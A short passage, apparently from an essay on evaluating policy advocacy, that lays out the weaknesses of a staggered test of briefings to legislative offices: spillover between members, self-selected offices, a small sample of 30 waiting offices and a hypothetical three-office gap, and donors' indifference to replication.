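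This design has limits too. Members talk to one another, so some of what they learned in February would reach the offices still waiting. The results would apply only to offices that accept such invitations. The sample is also small. If 6 of the 30 waiting offices and 9 of the briefed ones cosponsored a bill, support would be 50 percent higher among the briefed offices, but a gap of three offices could easily be luck. Several groups would have to run the same test and pool the results, and they have little incentive to try because the number of briefings already impresses donors.
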